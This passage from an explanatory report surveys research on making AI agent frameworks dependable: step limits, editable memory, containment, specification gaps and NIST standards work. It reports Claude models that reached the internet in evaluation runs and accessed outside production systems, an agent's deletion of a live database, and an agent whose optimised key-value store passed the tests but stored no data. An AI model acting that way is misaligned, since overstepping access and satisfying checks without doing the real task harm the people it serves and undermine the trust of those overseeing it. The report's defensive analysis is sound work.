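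Company case reports are even more selective. Bun and GitHub could have abandoned their ports quietly, and Sumner writes that he didn't expect his to work at first. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed in the same months. Accident reports are selective too, because the public mostly learns of accidents when a customer complains or an employee talks to a journalist. The two production accidents show that such damage happens, but not how often.

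Commercial interests may also influence what gets studied and reported. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies with products to sell gave gifts to support the research by Pan and colleagues, though the interviewers had no ties to the teams they interviewed. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, surveyed 1,300 professionals in 2024. Engineer's Codex is written anonymously by someone who works on a widely used agent. These interests don't make the figures false, and some of the least flattering numbers come from vendors, including Bun's 19 regressions and the .NET team's rejected pull requests. Reports like these are more useful than most polls because they count failures against a known total. Such public reports seem much rarer in customer service, finance and operations, where no compiler checks the work.

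## What researchers say should be built first

The companies in these reports made agents dependable mostly by restricting them. Researchers who study frameworks ask for a longer list of improvements, which they seldom rank. Rasheed and colleagues, for example, call for stronger memory, hybrid reasoning, lower cost, better error recovery and greater scalability, without saying which should come first.

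Most recommendations in the main studies fall under four priorities: control over an agent's run, better memory, containment, and specification and verification. The recommendation for hybrid reasoning, which would combine the language model with structured memory and symbolic or tool-based modules, is harder to justify because it seems to rest partly on the frameworks' doubtful mathematics scores.

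### Control of the run

A limit on steps, time or spending is the easiest of these remedies to build, and it works whatever the cause of the fault. With a daily limit of $50, Upsonic would have cost Rasheed and colleagues $50 instead of $1,434, but it still wouldn't have answered the questions. Error recovery can let an agent complete the task despite a fault, but it is much harder to build.

Wang and colleagues advise framework designers to build in "message cooling, context deduplication, and dynamic termination". They don't define these terms, but presumably message cooling limits how often agents write to each other, context deduplication removes repeated text from the prompt, and dynamic termination ends a run that has stopped making progress. All three are sensible responses to the loops in their data, but the researchers tested none of them. Dynamic termination is probably the riskiest,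 because agents often repeat steps in runs that later succeed.

Wang and colleagues also ask for built-in caching, better handling of simultaneous work, and migration guides to reduce version conflicts.

Orogat and colleagues recommend keeping orchestration shallow and adding coordination only when a task requires it, which would reduce the need for control. Their overhead test is weak evidence about long repairs, but Kim and colleagues' results on GitHub issues support the same advice.

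### Memory that a team can correct

The best argument for building memory first is that neither a spending limit nor a sandbox gives the shop's agent a record of why the company rejected a fix in March.

Orogat and colleagues recommend choosing a memory design to suit the task and never relying on a larger context window instead. Their experiment used context windows too small to justify such an absolute rule. They also prefer retrieval for recalling facts, but hybrid memory performed better.

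The researchers' more important request is for memory that developers can edit. They want frameworks to resolve contradictions in memory and to support "dependency-aware" deletion, which also removes whatever the agent derived from a deleted fact. They also want teams to be able to audit the procedures that agents learn and return to earlier versions.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a position paper from Berkeley. Each stored lesson would have supporting evidence, a scope, an owner, conditions that trigger a review, and a test of whether it still works. For example, if an agent learns to double its timeouts because a web service is slow, the team should retire that lesson once somebody fixes the service.

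Krentsel and colleagues also warn that this is hard to maintain. Earlier rule-based expert systems stored experts' judgments as explicit rules, which became inconsistent and expensive to update. Agents can produce candidate lessons faster than people can check them, so a team may do better with twenty reviewed lessons than with thousands of unreviewed ones.

### Containment

Limiting what an agent can reach protects against rare failures that tests can miss. Krentsel and colleagues describe Anthropic's review of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs. In three of them, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and accessed the production systems of outside organizations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

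Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that tested 300 runs would have a 0.6% chance of seeing the problem. A rule that blocked outgoing traffic would have prevented all three.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating agent-written software as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise. An agent can do damage without malicious intent if it pursues its task too literally. They would deny access by default, isolate the code, and expose it to real use in stages. A new version would run first on recorded data, then on a copy of live traffic that doesn't affect users, then for a small group of customers, and finally for everyone. Before any customer used the new version, the team would test its ability to undo the release.

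Containment must also cover stored memory, because a false policy note there can corrupt an agent's decisions without breaking any access rule. The main weakness of containment is that it limits harm but doesn't make the work correct. For example, a repair agent confined to the payment code can still write a bad payment fix.

### Specification and verification

Krentsel and colleagues give the most developed argument for this priority. A coding agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts it:

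E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the written requirements. M is the set of assumptions about the environment where the program will run, not the language model. But the company wants the program, P, to satisfy its actual intent, I, in the real world, W. The difference between R and I is the requirement gap, and the difference between M and W is the model gap.

Their main example is a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. An agent asked to speed one up made it six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but the new version no longer stored the data. The benchmark generated its values from a starting number, so the program saved that number and recalculated the values when asked. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever customers supply, and a model gap, because the benchmark used predictable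 values, unlike the data real customers store.

A formal proof that P satisfies R under M wouldn't have helped, because it can't cover what R and M leave out. Adding reviewing agents doesn't close these gaps either if they all read the same incomplete requirements. Both gaps can close in a small, fixed domain. For example, an 8-bit adder must return (x + y) mod 256, and a designer can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs, although that check doesn't cover the adder's power use.

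Krentsel and colleagues expect more capable agents to change which gaps remain, without eliminating them. A better agent may learn the usual rules for deleting files but still not know whether deleted files should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. Somebody with authority has to decide that. The remaining gaps may also become harder to find.

This is a persuasive argument that nobody can certify the gaps as closed, but it doesn't show that the gaps will stay large. A stronger model might prompt the user about the backup before writing any code, and the remaining failures could become rare enough for many companies to accept. Krentsel and colleagues themselves call for research on how the frequency and cost of such failures change as agents improve.

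Researchers want agents to ask a person when plausible readings of the requirements lead to different behavior, or when a new case falls outside earlier decisions. For example, an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 should ask about its first four-figure refund. If nobody is available, it should take only actions it can reverse.

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes a document for recording what an agent may do. This "Agentic Job Description" has five parts, which the online shop could fill in as follows:

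- Mission: each customer pays once per order.
- Workplace: the payment repository, the test database and the engineers who approve changes.
- Scope: the agent may edit payment code but not refund code, and may not deploy.
- Operational context: the payment rules, earlier repairs and the March decision.
- Evaluation method: the tests pass, a duplicate click creates one charge in the payment service's records, and an engineer approves the change.

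The last part separates a "callback", which establishes what happened, from a "confirm", which establishes that the result is what people wanted. In one of Park's two examples, a travel-booking agent whose request succeeds still waits for the ticket to arrive by email before treating the trip as booked, and it asks the traveler to approve the itinerary. In the other, an agent may stop a dangerous machine by itself but needs a manager's approval to restart it or pay for parts.

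Both examples are conceptual, and Park is looking for partners to test the method. Park also overstates the theory by writing that a formula "proves" that an agent will inevitably become trustworthy as it accumulates verified knowledge. The formula assumes this outcome. If a faulty check confirms a false result, the agent will store it as knowledge and could get worse.

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, would go further and start with a traditional agent, whose goals and rules are explicit, then let a language model handle specific parts. They argue that a wrong action can be worse than none, because other agents may build on it before anybody notices. They also want messages between agents to have fixed meanings. For example, asking an agent whether it knows a guest's arrival time shouldn't lead it to contact the guest. They acknowledge that traditional agents can't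 handle situations nobody programmed them for. A company could limit this problem by fixing the order of approvals and deployment while leaving the repair to the model.

### The case for using less framework

Some developers would rather remove framework code than add to it. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, Zunic, technical chief of Browser Use, writes that the company's first browser agents had thousands of lines of abstractions and that "every experiment fought the framework". The company started again with a simple tool loop.

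Zunic argues that planning modules, output parsers and verification layers build in assumptions about how a model should work, which keep a better model from using what it has learned. For example, CrewAI's fixed plan format made correct reasoning fail in MAFBench. Wang and colleagues report that about 42% of developers found LangChain's nested abstractions a hindrance with complex or unusual requirements. One described going through seven layers of code to make a single change. But more than 78% credited LangChain and AutoGen with fast prototyping, so a framework may save time at first but slow developers down later.

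A short loop is also easier to test and repair, because an engineer can read all of it. *The loop is the product* (Saghir, 2026) presents a small library that lets developers write the loop as ordinary Python and inspect, interrupt or extend it at every step. Willison (2025) calls a basic tool loop the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the program that beginners usually write first.

However, Zunic's simple loop needed additions. It ended tasks too early when the model stopped calling tools, so the agent now has to call a "done" tool. Each description of a browser page could exceed 50 kilobytes, so the software keeps only the most recent ones. Zunic also concedes that a dependable loop needs retries, rate-limit handling, connection recovery, compaction and token tracking. Zunic calls these "solved problems", but Khan's crash tests of established frameworks suggest otherwise.

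Harrison Chase of LangChain answered this general criticism in *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* (2026). He argues that good frameworks encode best practices, reduce repetitive code and give large teams a common standard. LangGraph, for example, includes a runtime that preserves an agent's state during long tasks. Chase accepts that the original LangChain was too opinionated and that a framework may be more than a simple request needs. His company has built three generations of frameworks in about three years, which shows it can adapt but also supports the complaint that a framework's assumptions date quickly.

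Neither side offers a controlled comparison, and both have products to promote. Zunic released the new loop as a software kit, and LangChain sells a monitoring service that works with or without its frameworks. Both accept that somebody must write the code for recovery and context management, and their main disagreement is whether each company should maintain its own.

Their disagreement matters more for permissions. Zunic would start by giving the model as much freedom as possible, then restrict it based on tests. That is reasonable in a disposable browser, but if the model has access to a live database, the first failed test could destroy the data.

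### Which remedies researchers have tested

The table combines these recommendations with the experiments and audits described earlier. "Tested" means somebody measured the remedy's effect, often in a simulator or on a small set of tasks.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | Tested or proposed | Support in major frameworks, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, time and spending limits | Endless loops, hung commands | Tested in part; some limits also stop healthy runs | Yes. LangGraph limits steps and Anthropic's kit can limit cost |
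| Capped retries | Temporary tool faults | Tested | Varies. Google's ADK 2.0 has them; OpenAI's SDK and LangChain's ready-made agent lacked them in Iannillo and colleagues' setups |
| Checkpoints and resumption | Crashes, repeated actions | Tested | Common but unreliable. CrewAI and LangGraph releases from July repeated completed work |
| Message cooling, deduplication, dynamic termination | Agents that flood each other with text | Proposed by Wang and colleagues | In part. LangChain can condense old messages |
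| Memory revision and linked deletion | Outdated facts | Tested in part; existing products often miss implied conflicts | Not built into the four frameworks in MAFBench |
| Limited permissions and sandboxes | Mistaken or hostile actions | Tested | Yes, usually optional. OpenAI's SDK has sandboxes; LangChain and Microsoft offer human approval |
| Checks on memory entries | Memory poisoning | Tested against one kind of attack | Absent from the three frameworks that Hossain and colleagues audited, using older documentation |
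| Written job description | Work outside the agent's authority, missing context | Proposed by Park | Developers write their own instructions and permissions |
| Checking results in the target system | Duplicate actions, false reports of success | Tested in simulators | Mostly left to developers |
| Staged release with rollback | Faults that tests miss | Established for ordinary software; proposed for agents by Krentsel and colleagues | Mostly a job for deployment tools |

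Frameworks mostly offer the remedies that count or block things such as steps, dollars or tool calls. They help much less with deciding which fact is current or whether a repair does what the company wants, probably because those answers depend on the company.

### Standards work

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the initiative covers interoperability, identity and security. The law firm Pillsbury encouraged companies to comment by deadlines in March and April.

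NIST has since published posts on agent identity, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Identity matters for containment because a company can't give two agents different permissions if both use the same engineer's login. The trace also might not show which agent deployed a faulty change.

On security, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sets out a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and for ways to reduce the damage. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, and is taking comments until December 18. A shared vocabulary would make audits easier to compare, but a company couldn't tell from it whether LangGraph or CrewAI is safe enough.

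Advice on incidents is more practical. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including technical controls, monitoring, shutdown and a check that containment works before agents resume. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

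The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The deletion of Lemkin's database would probably qualify. A successful prompt injection would not, because the attacker directed the action. General guidance is less advanced: in November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update of the agency's incident response guidelines as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

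The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that governs MCP, works on shared interfaces, which address Wang and colleagues' request for standard connections between frameworks. But a standard connection can carry harmful requests as easily as useful ones, so companies still need permissions and checks.

### How the order depends on what an agent can do

Krentsel and colleagues argue that a company should put more effort into assurance as the risk grows, which can change what it should build first. Suppose a read-only assistant answers 1,000 questions about the shop's code each month. If 5% of the answers are wrong and each wastes $20 of an engineer's time, the errors cost $1,000. Another agent deploys 1,000 changes a month, and only 0.2% are faulty, but each faulty change costs $50,000, so its errors cost $100,000.

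For the read-only assistant, the company can start with a spending limit and a rule against sending source code outside the company, which are both quick to set up. Most of the remaining effort should go into memory, because the assistant is useful only if it finds the right code and the decisions behind it. Verification can be lighter, since an engineer reads each answer before acting on it.

For the deploying agent, containment should come first. Halving faulty changes would save $50,000 a month. If the shop instead released each change to 1% of customers first and caught every fault there, it would save $99,000 a month, assuming losses are proportional to the number of customers affected. Specification and verification come next, because the shop can stop a bad release only if it has defined what counts as bad. The agent then needs error recovery that won't repeat a refund or a deployment.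 Advanced memory can wait, because the team can keep a few binding rules in a file that people review.

Staged release doesn't help with actions that affect every customer at once, such as deleting the order database. For those, the shop needs to deny the agent permission or require human approval, and it needs to keep backups that the agent can't reach.
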